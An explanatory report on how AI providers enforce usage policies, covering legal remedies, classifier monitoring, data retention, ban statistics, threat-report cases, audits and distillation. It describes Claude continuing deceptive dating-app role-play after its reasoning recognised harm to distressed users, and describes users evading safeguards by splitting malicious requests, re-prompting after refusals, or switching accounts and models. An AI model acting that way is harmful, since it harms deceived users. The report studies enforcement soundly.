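A rule against phishing does not raise the same issue, because it restricts fraud rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley likewise thought that rules against competition would be harder to enforce than rules on responsible use. Rules against competition could also conflict with competition law. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, restricts agreements that prevent people from doing business, though courts judge agreements between companies case by case.

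#### Copyright

A copyright claim could succeed even against someone who never agreed to the provider's terms. US law also allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a person wilfully copies, if the owner registered the work in time.

To sue for copyright infringement, a provider must hold a copyright in the output. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, which excludes text that a model produced without enough human creativity. Even if a person contributed enough, the author would normally be the customer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement assigned any rights it had in outputs to the customer outright. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer complies with its terms, so it might keep them when a customer breaks those terms, though it may have no rights in the outputs to begin with.

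A provider has a better copyright claim if someone steals its software or documentation, which people wrote. Its claim to stolen weights is more doubtful, because an automated training process produces them. Trade secret law may protect weights that a provider has kept confidential, but not weights it has published.

#### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law in the hiQ case, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not break the Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, because his improper purpose did not make his access unauthorised. A developer who uses a valid API key to write phishing emails probably does not break the Act either, though the phishing itself is a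 crime.

A provider has a stronger case once it has withdrawn a customer's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A suspended customer who returns under a false name therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who only broke the policy.

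Microsoft brought the most prominent case of this kind in December 2024. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, alleged that a group had stolen API keys from its paying customers. According to its complaint, the group built software that used the keys to generate images and evade the safety filters, then sold access to others, who made thousands of harmful images. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the group's customers had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

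Microsoft sued under several laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright and trademark law, and a law against organised crime. A federal court in Virginia let it seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the group and helped it gather evidence.

Microsoft's lawsuit was a success, but it provides little evidence about whether usage policies are enforceable. The defendants had allegedly used stolen keys, so Microsoft did not have to show that breaking a policy makes access unauthorised. It would have a harder case against a paying customer who made the same images with their own key. Civil judgments also have limits, since a US court's award is difficult to collect from individuals in Iran or Vietnam.

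### Why providers suspend accounts instead

A lawsuit or arbitration requires evidence, lawyers and a defendant the provider can find. To suspend a customer, Anthropic need only reasonably believe that the customer or one of its users has broken the policy. It promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer, though not necessarily in advance, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. To end the contract for a breach, however, it must give 30 days' notice and let the customer correct the problem.

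Anthropic can also warn a customer or slow its requests, which is useful when the breach is minor or the evidence is unclear. OpenAI also has a financial sanction. It normally protects API customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but a customer can lose that protection by ignoring or disabling relevant safety features.

Suspending an account stops a fraudster who needs the model to answer each victim, at least until they find another account or model. But the provider has little power over phishing emails the fraudster has already generated. Facebook could demand that Kogan delete its users' data, whereas Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of their outputs and do not require former customers to delete them.

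Suspension also doesn't compensate victims. The retired teacher who sent her savings to a fraudster could sue the fraudster if she found them, and might try to sue the software firm or the AI company for negligence. The usage policy could serve as evidence that the AI company had foreseen such fraud, but it probably wouldn't give her a contractual right to payment.

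## How do AI providers detect and act on violations through an API?

An AI provider has an advantage over a data platform because developers have to come back to it every time they use the model. Once Facebook had sent Kogan the birthdays and page likes he asked for, it could not see what he did with them. When someone uses an app built on a model behind an API, each request goes to servers that the provider or its cloud partner runs, where software can log the request, refuse it, or cut off the account that sent it.

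The provider still sees only part of what happens. A bank clerk and a fraudster could use identical words to request a polite letter from a bank about a late payment. The provider often cannot tell which of the developer's users made the request, and it cannot see whether anyone sends the letter. Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests, so somebody has to keep a record of what customers write. Many business customers object to this, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting some of them hold the records themselves.

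### Automated checks

A provider learns a little about a customer at sign-up, such as the customer's country and payment details. OpenAI also has an identity check for API customers, but an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verifies the organisation and not the individual users.

Classifiers, programs that sort requests by how risky they look, do most of the early detection. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the procedure for GPT-5 and later models.

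1. A classifier assigns each request a level of risk.
2. If a customer repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to the model.

Seven days is too slow to stop a quick fraud, but OpenAI may also hold back the model's response to a suspected user while it runs further checks. If the response fails those checks, the user receives nothing.

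These measures cover some kinds of misuse better than others. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual users over suspicious biological or chemical activity, so a subscriber who poses as a bank would have to come to its attention in some other way. It has separate rules for its specialised hacking and security models, including GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a customer may temporarily lose access to those models if its traffic crosses certain thresholds, and that the system may sometimes flag legitimate security research.

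### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its classifier flags 90% of the malicious accounts and, by mistake, 0.1% of the honest ones. It would then flag 900 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

- There are 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 malicious accounts, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
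- There are 9,999,000 honest accounts, and it flags about 10,000 of them.
- The share of flags that are right is 900 ÷ (900 + 9,999), or about 8%.

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off about eleven honest customers for each abuser. A classifier that caught all 1,000 malicious accounts would barely raise the share of correct flags, to 9%. Reducing false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% of honest accounts would raise that share to 47%.

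A provider can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags before it acts, as OpenAI does, or by having a person check each case. Both methods give the abuser more time. Checking by hand is also expensive. If an investigator needed ten minutes per account, the 10,900 flags would take about 1,800 hours to check. A provider that received that many every week would need about 45 full-time investigators.

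### Stored traffic and human investigators

Some misuse can't be seen in any single request. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a security engineer, but together they may point to an attack.

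Stolen API keys pose a similar problem, because the requests come through the account of a real customer that has already passed any sign-up checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such theft is difficult to detect unless the company can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These logs may include customers' requests, the model's responses and the classifiers' results. Anthropic keeps traffic to its strongest models for 30 days for the same purpose. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic's staff cannot normally read these conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records each review.

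Human investigators can connect accounts and work out what they are for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer over a romance scam probably run from Cambodia. The main evidence was the scammers' own requests. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The scammers also asked for help connecting their website to OpenAI's API, and for daily reports estimating how much money they could take from each victim.

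Because few abusers are this frank, investigators also use indirect signs. In another case, people drafting emails supposedly from a Hong Kong company wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and worked mainland business hours. They also used VPNs, which hide a user's location. None of these signs alone proves abuse, since millions of honest people share them.

The romance scam also shows how much a provider cannot see. The scammers talked to victims on the messaging app Telegram and took payment through banks and digital wallets. Their requests suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

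### Warnings, bans and appeals

OpenAI says that when it decides how to respond to a violation, it considers how serious the violation was, whether the customer had broken the rules before, and what the law requires.

How much a ban hurts depends on who receives it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an account costs $20 and survives for two weeks on average before the provider closes it. An abuser who buys a new one each time pays:

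$20 ÷ 2 weeks = $10 a week

If the provider closed each account within a day, the cost would rise to $140 a week. Either sum is small for a scam that takes in thousands of dollars a day. An honest software firm loses far more from a ban, because its product stops working for all its customers. Bans therefore give an established business good reason to police its users, but do little to deter a fraudster who can easily open another account. One argument for checking identities before granting access is that it makes accounts harder to replace. If each new account also required $100 worth of false documents and effort, the abuser would pay $60 a week.

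Customers banned by mistake need a way to appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and the company overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. This rate does not show how many bans were correct, because Anthropic was reviewing its own decisions and appeals were few compared with the 1.45 million accounts it banned in those six months. Some honest users may have decided that an appeal was not worth the trouble.

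OpenAI lets customers who lose access to its cyber models ask for it back before the usual seven days are up. But it says it cannot currently unblock individual end users it has blocked under the GPT-5 rules.

### Blocking one user without cutting off the developer

In the letter-writing example, the software firm can help the AI company tell the fraudster from honest subscribers by attaching an end-user identifier to each request. This code stays the same for each subscriber but does not reveal who they are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers create it by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a string of characters that does not show the original.

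If the AI company finds that one code keeps appearing on requests to impersonate a bank, it can block that subscriber and keep serving everyone else. It can also tell the software firm which code to investigate. The firm can match the code to a name in its own records, so the AI company does not need to know who the subscriber is.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, though developers have a strong reason to use them with its cyber models. OpenAI may suspend a developer's whole organisation over suspicious activity if the developer sends no identifiers. If the developer sends a different one for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

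Identifiers can also reach AI providers through an intermediary such as Vercel, whose *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how developers can pass them on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With such an identifier, Anthropic could act against one pupil who misused the homework chatbot without affecting the other schools.

The weakness of these codes is that the developer assigns them. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which OpenAI cannot do for them. A careless developer makes the codes much less useful, and a dishonest one could make them meaningless, in which case the provider still has to suspend the developer. The codes therefore work best when an honest business has a few bad users, which is probably the most common situation.

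### Sharing with other companies and the police

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic also responds to data requests from governments and police, including emergency ones.

Providers have more choice over whether to share information about fraud and hacking. OpenAI says it works with other companies and the authorities against scams, and OpenAI (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, among its partners. This cooperation matters because abusers often use several companies' models, and a ban at one provider does not affect an account at another.

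### Who keeps the records

Some businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's responses after processing them. Automated systems can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot later compare it with others. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. The mobile carriers similarly left it to the companies at the end of the chain to obtain consent.

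In June 2026, Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer with zero data retention and began requiring 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them. In a risk report that August, it conceded that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". A week or so later, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which it said could find patterns of misuse without giving its staff access to what customers wrote. Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. It reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

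Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is still the default, although *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the company's announcement as a reversal. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and to Mythos 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Eligible businesses may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work until they can move to the new system. Anthropic can withdraw that option, for example if a customer misuses it.

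| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can examine a flagged case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer; OpenAI sees only the type of risk and its severity |
| Anthropic's strongest models, default | Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
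| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Customer |

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with advance notice. It may then store their content encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may keep content its classifiers flag and have people read it.

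Both new systems will probably preserve much of the automated detection, because software can still compare requests over time. They differ in what happens after a flag. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company receives a narrow signal about the type of activity and can use it to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can show OpenAI the relevant content. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

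Anthropic's approach is sensible if the problem is a stolen key or an employee misusing the model, since the customer also wants to stop it. It is weaker if the customer is the abuser, because the warning then goes to the abuser. Live checks on each request still apply, and some customers, such as large banks, are unlikely to use the model for romance scams. But the approach depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers.

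#### Encryption and resellers

The provider's software can check a request when it arrives, even if the customer later stores it encrypted with a key that the provider does not have, because the model can only process readable text. The encryption does prevent the provider's staff from reading the stored copy. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of keys that customers control.

When an AI provider sells its model through a reseller, another company may do the monitoring. If a business buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. Pogorelec reported that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the cloud company also runs the safeguards. No single company then has all the traffic to the model, which probably makes it harder to connect related accounts on different clouds.

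### The privacy cost

The objection to monitoring is that a provider has to store the words of many honest customers to find a few abusers. Businesses raised this objection most effectively. Willing reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's strongest models because of the 30-day rule, and that Microsoft had restricted its own internal use. Many of these businesses handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. If they add a company that stores this data, they may also have to notify all their clients and rewrite contracts.

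Anthropic replied that it had never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission, and that catching attacks spread over many sessions and accounts required retaining records. The security argument is good, but the later systems suggest that the provider did not need to hold the records itself. More than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, helped design Anthropic's alternative.

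Ordinary users have had no such influence. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover the free version of ChatGPT or its Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans. People who use another company's app may not know which AI provider stores what they write. The Facebook users whose friends took Kogan's quiz were in a similar position, although an AI provider that keeps messages to look for fraud has a much better reason than Kogan did.

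Anthropic also says it may keep some records from its business products for far longer than 30 days: flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If its flags were as unreliable as those in the invented example, about eleven of every twelve affected accounts would belong to honest users. Police could ask for those records, and someone could steal them. A provider could reduce the harm by deleting a flagged conversation as soon as a reviewer clears it.

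## How well does enforcement of AI usage policies work?

Enforcement of AI usage policies works fairly well when a request is plainly harmful, or when the customer is an established business that would suffer from losing its account. It works poorly against people who expect bans and keep other accounts ready. Providers have published many examples of misuse they caught, but nobody knows what share of all misuse these represent. Outside testers have also found violations that a keyword search would have revealed.

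### What the providers count

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025 it banned 1.45 million, about twice as many as in the first half. The company does not appear to have published figures for 2026 yet.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
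|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

Anthropic doubled its bans but overturned a similar share of appealed bans in each period, so there is no obvious sign that it became less careful. The increase does not show that enforcement improved, since bans can rise because misuse has grown, detection has improved, or the company has more customers.

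Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the US child safety clearing house in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. It first described finding known images by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list, and later added classifiers to that description. Much of the eightfold increase may therefore be material that Anthropic would previously have missed.

The number of banned accounts also differs from the number of abusers. Some of the operations described below used thousands of accounts each, while a single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic's totals do not separate API customers from chatbot users, and they appear to include people the company banned only for being in an unsupported country.

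Ban counts also leave out the misuse that nobody caught. Suppose independent researchers found 200 abusive accounts by their own methods, and the provider had already banned 60 of them. The provider's detection rate for that kind of abuse would then be about:

60 ÷ 200 = 30%

The estimate would hold only if the researchers' 200 accounts were about as easy to detect as the rest. No AI provider seems to have published such a comparison.

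OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave no new total. It described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI had banned for writing deceptive social media posts. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity prices. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy.

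Most of those posts attracted little or no attention. That may mean OpenAI acted in time, but influence operations often fail to find an audience anyway. It is hard to say how much the ban achieved without a similar, uninterrupted campaign to compare it with.

### Two operations that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The company rarely says how long an operation had been using Claude before it noticed.

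#### A month on stolen keys

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supplied their software. The month-long campaign ran entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and its requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners.

The hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. One breach exposed about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker combined the stolen material with data from earlier leaks and published a dark web tool that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic concluded that one person had built the whole system.

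In one of Anthropic's cases, a usage policy could do little to stop a hacker who was using customers' accounts, because the hacker had never agreed to one and the customers who had were victims. Closing their accounts would have stopped the attack but also cut off honest businesses. In another case, criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks.

#### Dating apps with invented people

A China-based studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages for their fake members. About three-quarters of the profiles shown to users were AI personas, although the apps claimed that all the members were human. The rest belonged to paid workers who handled tasks such as live video calls. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting once they reached a limit.

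Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Anthropic does not say when the studio began using Claude, so the delay before detection is unknown.

This is a clear case of downstream misuse by a developer. Each request looked like ordinary role-play, which many companion apps offer legitimately, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in the conversation. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, its reasoning identified the harm but it continued the role-play.

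#### Who noticed first

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its report through its own detection or investigations. Investigative researchers told it about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to a network in Kenya. The mobile carriers learned of all three known cases of location tracking from outsiders. The comparison favours Anthropic partly because its report consists of cases it solved, but it also suggests that a provider with access to the traffic can find misuse that a data platform would miss.

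### What outside testers found

#### An audit of 782 chatbots

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of compliance with OpenAI's rules. The test examined custom GPTs, chatbots that users create by giving ChatGPT instructions, files or connections to other services. OpenAI reviews these chatbots before their creators can publish them in its GPT Store.

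The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and were able to test 782 of the chatbots they found. For each one, an AI model wrote five direct requests meant to get it to break a relevant rule. The same model then judged the responses against a detailed version of the rule. A chatbot failed if any of its responses broke the rule.

Overall, 459 chatbots failed, or 58.7%. The results varied enormously by subject:

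- 98.0% of the romantic chatbots failed, because OpenAI did not allow chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship.
- About two-thirds of the academic chatbots failed, usually by offering help that counted as cheating.
- Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity chatbots failed a rule against compromising other people's privacy.

The overall rate does not apply to the whole store, since the researchers deliberately searched for risky subjects. The automated judge also made mistakes. In a check against 40 responses that a person had labelled, it was right about 39 times. If its errors were always false alarms, a chatbot that gave five acceptable responses would still fail about 12% of the time:

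1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12

The 7.4% result for cybersecurity could therefore be mostly error. But errors on that scale cannot explain a 98% failure rate, and anyone could have found the romantic chatbots by searching the store for "girlfriend".

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and traced most violations to them. The chatbot creators' instructions tended to strengthen the models' existing tendencies. This probably explains why compliance varied by subject. The models already refused most requests to spy on people, so the chatbots mostly followed that rule. But the models would flirt or write essays, so compliance in those areas depended on OpenAI's review of each chatbot, which let most of the romantic and academic ones through. Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit with current ones.

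*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) surveyed 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 of their connections to other services. Several of these connections gathered passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what data they collected.

#### The teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG (Public Interest Research Group) reported that Kumma had told testers how to find and light matches and had discussed sex in detail. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) covers AI toys.

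OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy said it was pausing all product sales and beginning a company-wide safety audit, the technology site Futurism reported.

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew of the problem. But it found out from a consumer group that had talked to the toy, even though every conversation had passed through OpenAI's model. Buying and testing each toy advertised as using its technology would have cost little compared with the traffic monitoring OpenAI already does.

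A provider may not know which products use its model. When reporters asked OpenAI about sexual conversations with a toy made by Alilo, it replied that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from Alilo's web domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo's traffic reached the API some other way, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

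In a March 2026 follow-up, PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Some sellers may have falsely named a well-known model, so the advertisements do not prove which models the toys use. PIRG also built its own teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reported. In response, OpenAI said that its rules protecting minors applied to every developer using its API and that it ran classifiers to help enforce them, Futurism reported.

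These toy tests are the closest thing to an independent audit of apps built on AI APIs in 2026. They show that violations are easy to find in one product category, but they don't measure how common violations are elsewhere.

### Where banned users go

FoloToy soon replaced OpenAI. When AFP checked FoloToy's website after the suspension, Kumma was still available at the same price. According to the site, the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had enforced its policy, but children could still receive an AI-powered bear, and OpenAI no longer had any control over what the bear said.

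Other banned users return to the same provider. One man in Bangladesh produced fake political news with 29 Claude accounts, moving between them to avoid limits and detection. OpenAI also caught a probable Russian influence operation for a second time in 2025. It used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observed that people may use different models at different stages of their work, so no single provider sees the whole operation.

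The best-documented case of a banned user returning involves a platform for life-science researchers. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to the platform, which served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and banned all the associated accounts. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform further under new identities within weeks. The platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

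Abusers can also buy access from unauthorised resellers. Thieves sell stolen keys to these resellers through brokers, and the resellers replace each key when it stops working. Banning a reseller's account does not identify its customers, who can move to another reseller. Providers also cannot rely on flow-down clauses, which require resellers to apply the provider's rules to their customers, because a reseller that lies about its own identity is unlikely to enforce those rules. One group also cheated its customers by advertising discounted access to Claude, secretly supplying a different model, and stealing their login details.

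Enforcement that only pushes an abuser to another tool can still reduce harm if that tool is worse. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers kept the work off its stronger models, so the researcher relied on two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the company's own assessment, but a weaker model plausibly made less difference.

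Enforcement is less useful when it pushes abusers to a competitor, unless providers warn each other. In the encouraging case of the Kenyan network, OpenAI noticed someone returning after a ban and told Anthropic, which found and removed a related operation on Claude.

### Distillation: the hardest test

Distillation is especially hard to police because the offenders can be large companies with skilled engineers, and because their goal is the model's answers themselves. Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. The requests came mostly through networks of fraudulent accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys.

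| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic produced these figures and attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The totals also cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies.

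Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Moonshot's traffic was harder to notice in any single account. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. On average, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is no more than an ordinary user might send.

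The other two companies relied on intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services. Banning SenseTime's own accounts could not have prevented that purchase. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, probably to collect customers' conversations.

#### Is it misuse?

Distillation is a standard way to train AI models, and Anthropic calls it legitimate. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to large, covert campaigns that copy its models' abilities without permission. Using fraudulent accounts and stolen cards is wrong whatever the purpose. A company that paid under its real name and trained on the models' answers would mainly be breaking a contract term that protects Anthropic's business.

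Anthropic also argues, on safety grounds, that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. In Anthropic's research, distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training examples contained little about either subject. If that is right, a company could end up with a more dangerous model without intending to. But the argument would apply equally to a competitor that bought the same answers openly, without fraud.

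The campaigns also exposed the data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their customers' requests to Anthropic and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work. Those requests included private company documents and working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic's investigators examined the traffic, which helped uncover the deception but also gave Anthropic access to the secrets of people who thought they were dealing with another company.

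#### Some success with stronger safeguards

Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. After the model's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it considered their protections weaker. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is not available to the public.

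Anthropic has since made Claude's reasoning harder to copy, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. These measures may make a campaign harder, but they cannot recover answers companies have already collected. Distillation also weakens an AI provider's main advantage over a data platform, which is that customers need to keep coming back. A customer that has copied enough of the model's abilities no longer needs to.

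### Results on the five tests

The evidence is strongest for prevention, which comes mainly from the models and filters. Claude refused nine out of ten of one Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the hacker divided the work into harmless-looking tasks. In another case, a user connected to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens as targets for the authorities. The refusals prevented some misuse, though neither case shows what the users would have achieved without Claude.

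The share of violations that providers detect is unknown. Providers can find complex operations that an outsider would struggle to see, yet OpenAI missed romantic chatbots in its own store. Investigators may concentrate on hostile governments and organised crime and give little attention to ordinary developers. That would be a reasonable use of scarce staff, but it would leave the people who use those developers' products relying on journalists and consumer groups to find violations.

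Providers act quickly when a filter can block a request, but much more slowly when they have to work out what an account is for. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic removed the network's account. The network was already coordinating articles in September 2025, and the earliest bans in Anthropic's report date from December. Anthropic nevertheless says it disrupted the network "early", before the network built a real audience. Enforcement speed would be much easier to judge if providers published the time between an account's first known violation and its ban.

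Threat reports may understate deterrence, because they leave out anyone the rules discouraged. But the operators who came back within days clearly did not consider a ban a serious punishment. FoloToy had more at stake, and it announced a safety audit after the suspension. Bad publicity just before Christmas may have worried it as much as the loss of GPT-4o.

Enforcement is weakest at repairing harm already done. Anthropic contacted victims of one hacking group to help limit the damage, but its account of the dating apps doesn't mention refunds or any warning to the 25,000 people who had talked to its model. In some cases, the harmful product also keeps working after the ban. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not shut down the system because it runs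 on local computers with a different AI model.

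## Does vetting who gets access work better than policing use?

Vetting probably works better than policing use when an ability, such as writing code that breaks into computers, is dangerous and few people have a good reason to use it. Vetting is impractical for ordinary apps, and OpenAI gave up reviewing those within three years of opening its API. There is little evidence either way, and no provider appears to have published a rate of misuse among vetted customers. Outsiders also reportedly gained access to one of the most closely guarded models of 2026 on the day Anthropic announced it.

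### Shevlane's argument

When Shevlane set out structured access in 2022, AI researchers were debating which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow for technology with both good and bad uses, because no choice about how much to publish would allow only the good ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried that it produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. The chatbot was useless without that code but worked fully for anyone who found a substitute online.

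An interface avoids this problem, because the provider can offer different abilities to different customers and limit how many requests each one makes. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that screen each order for DNA before making it. The controls on use he describes depend on controls on modification and copying, since vetting achieves little if an approved customer can pass a copy of the model to someone the provider would have refused.

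Shevlane expected critics to object that structured access centralises power in companies that profit from selling access. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and suggested a shared repository of many developers' models, with experts deciding who could use them. Today the companies that develop the leading models decide who can use them, increasingly together with the US government, and no comparable repository has that role.

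### OpenAI's early reviews

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to a limited group of approved customers. It also reviewed every application built on GPT-3, its language model at the time, before the developer could launch it. It asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Developers were told to expect a reply within about two business days.

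By March 2021, more than 300 applications were live and tens of thousands of developers were using the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could start experimenting immediately, but it still reviewed their applications before launch. The company said better safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) added that OpenAI had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

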